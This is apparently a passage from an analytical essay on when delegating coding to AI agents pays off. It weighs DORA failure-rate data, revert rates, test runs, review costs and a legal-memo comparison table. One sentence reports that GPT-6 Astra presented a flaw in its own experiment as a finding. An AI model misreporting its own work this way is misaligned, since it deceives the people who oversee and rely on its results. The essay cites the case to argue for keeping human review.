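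DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI-assisted development comes with a calculator. In the sample case that InfoQ (2026) describes, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, and the extra downtime costs $344,000. This cost, called the "instability tax", is the last term of the formula. The one-point rise is an assumption that users can change, so the $344,000, like the $6,500 above, is not a measurement. DORA (2026) also lists costs that are harder to calculate, including damage to a company's reputation.

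A small rise in the failure rate can mean many more failures when the number of releases also grows. A team that makes 100 releases a month with a 5% failure rate has five failures. If AI doubles its releases and the rate rises to 6%, it has twelve.

These surveys are fairly weak evidence about agents. They rely on what people report, and companies that adopt AI quickly may take more risks in other ways. The change failure rate includes problems unrelated to AI-written code and leaves out defects nobody has noticed yet. The technology writer Jennifer Riggins, whom Coelho interviewed, points out that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent. The results therefore mostly concern assistants that suggest code to a person who is still writing it.

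No newer survey will resolve this question soon. Circei (2026) reports in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that DORA announced in September 2026 that it would not run one that year. Circei runs a company that sells engineering measurements and so has an interest in filling the gap, but points out that a company can measure its defect rate before AI only while it still has work from before AI to measure. Without that figure, it can't calculate how much higher the rate is with AI.

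### Defects in agent code that projects accepted

The formula requires the rates of hidden defects in accepted agent work and in comparable human work. The benchmark results in earlier sections don't provide them, because nobody released the patches to users. Projects also review and correct real pull requests before merging them, which should remove some of the defects.

Reverted changes come closer, because they show that a project accepted a change and later removed it. Kraishan found that projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, which is some evidence for delegation. If the revert rate measured all hidden defects, the excess would be negative and delegation would be worthwhile however large the loss. But a revert requires someone to notice the problem, trace it to one change and decide that removing the change is easier than repairing it. A missing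 access check may meet none of these conditions. Agents may also get simpler tasks, which would lower their revert rate even if they were no more careful than humans.

Data from automated test runs suggest the opposite. CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests software, analysed more than 28 million runs for its 2026 report. daily.dev's summary, *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, reports that average activity rose 59% in a year, with almost all of the increase among the most productive teams, and that AI-generated code broke more often and took longer to fix. The tests caught many of these failures, so they count as extra labour and checking and are weak evidence about the defects that got through.

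The two results are compatible, because an agent could break the build more often while it works and still leave fewer faults that anyone reverts later. A better study would match agent and human changes by project, size and type of task, follow both for a year or more, and trace each later bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug. It should also record how carefully people reviewed each change, since review could account for much of any difference.

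### Whether programming is still ahead of law and strategy

Programming should arguably still be among the first things to delegate, because it remains much easier to check than most professional work. A court may take years to show whether a contract clause was sound, and a company that follows one strategy never learns how another would have done. Karpathy's essay on verifiability supports ranking programming ahead of such work. It puts code and mathematics among the tasks where AI improves fastest, and creative and strategic work among those that lag.

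In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but note that most evaluations of whether it can automate AI research use tasks with easily verifiable results. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

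Some of that gap between programming and research may come from how the tasks are graded. Automatic checkers usually score the verifiable tasks, while experts score the open-ended ones, and experts are harder to satisfy. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged far fewer of the models' patches than passed the tests. If experts graded both kinds of task, the gap would look narrower.

In Epoch's evaluation, people graded every task against the standard for employees. Hong and colleagues still found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. The tasks come from one small organisation, but the results suggest that lenient tests alone don't explain the gap.

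Ranking tasks by model performance, or by the cost of checking, can still give a different order from ranking them by the gain from delegation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent also drafts legal memos. Labour and agent costs are the same as before, but a lawyer has to check each memo, which costs $200. After the check, 5% of memos still have hidden defects, only one percentage point more than in human work.

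| Delegated work | Checking cost | Excess defects | Net gain at a loss of $1,000 | Net gain at a loss of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, tests only | $1 | 6 points | $329 | −$211 |
| Legal memo, lawyer's check | $200 | 1 point | $180 | $90 |
| Code, tests and review | $151 | −1 point | $249 | $339 |

If a team relies on tests alone and each defect costs more than about $4,000, the memo is the better task to delegate, even though checking it costs 200 times as much. Programming is again the better choice if a person also reviews the code. So I think programming remains the better task to delegate for teams that add review as the loss per defect grows, but the memo can be better for teams that rely only on tests. This result depends on how good each check is, and would change if the lawyer or code reviewer were careless.

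### Whether cheap checks reduce scrutiny

The opposing view is that people look less carefully when a check takes little effort and usually passes, so the excess loss is largest where trust is highest. The practitioner writing for LeadDev argues something similar, that a dashboard can show healthy figures for a system nobody can manage, and that AI has made this far worse. The argument is based on personal experience of reviews and outages, and is more about measures of delivery in general than about tests.

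A better automatic check can do harm if it replaces a better human one. Suppose new tests cut the hidden defects in the first example from 10% to 6%, so the team drops the $150 review, which had kept the rate at 3%. Twice as many defects now get through. Dropping the review still makes sense if a defect costs less than $5,000, because the team saves more than the extra defects cost. If a defect costs more than that, dropping the review is a mistake that can't be detected from the pass rate.

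There is some evidence that scrutiny falls. Karpathy could no longer remember the last time an agent needed correcting, and people had done little review of the web applications in which Deng and colleagues found so many vulnerabilities. But the audit didn't include similar applications that people had reviewed closely, so we can't tell from it how much the lack of scrutiny contributed.

DORA's work offers some evidence against the simple view that automated tests make people careless. Google Cloud lists strong automated testing among the things that keep a growing volume of changes from causing instability. If tests mainly made people careless, teams with better tests should have more instability. But teams that invest in tests may also review changes more carefully, so this doesn't settle what happens when a given team comes to trust its tests more.

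It can also be right to check work less closely when there is good evidence that it is reliable. Epoch began to automate its basic charts after people graded the model's attempts and found most of them acceptable. An agent's approval of its own work is a weaker reason to check less, since GPT-6 Astra presented a flaw in its own experiment as a finding.

A team can check whether its trust in passing tests is justified by having a careful reviewer read one in 20 of the passing changes it would otherwise have merged unread, chosen at random. At $150 a review, this adds $7.50 to the average cost of a change. A team with 1,000 such changes a month would review 50. If five had serious defects, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%, which is too wide a range to settle much. If reviewers kept finding defects at the same rate for ten months, the range would narrow to about 7.5% to 13%. With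 the costs in the first example and a human defect rate of 4%, delegation on tests alone would then break even at a loss of between $4,300 and $11,000 per defect.
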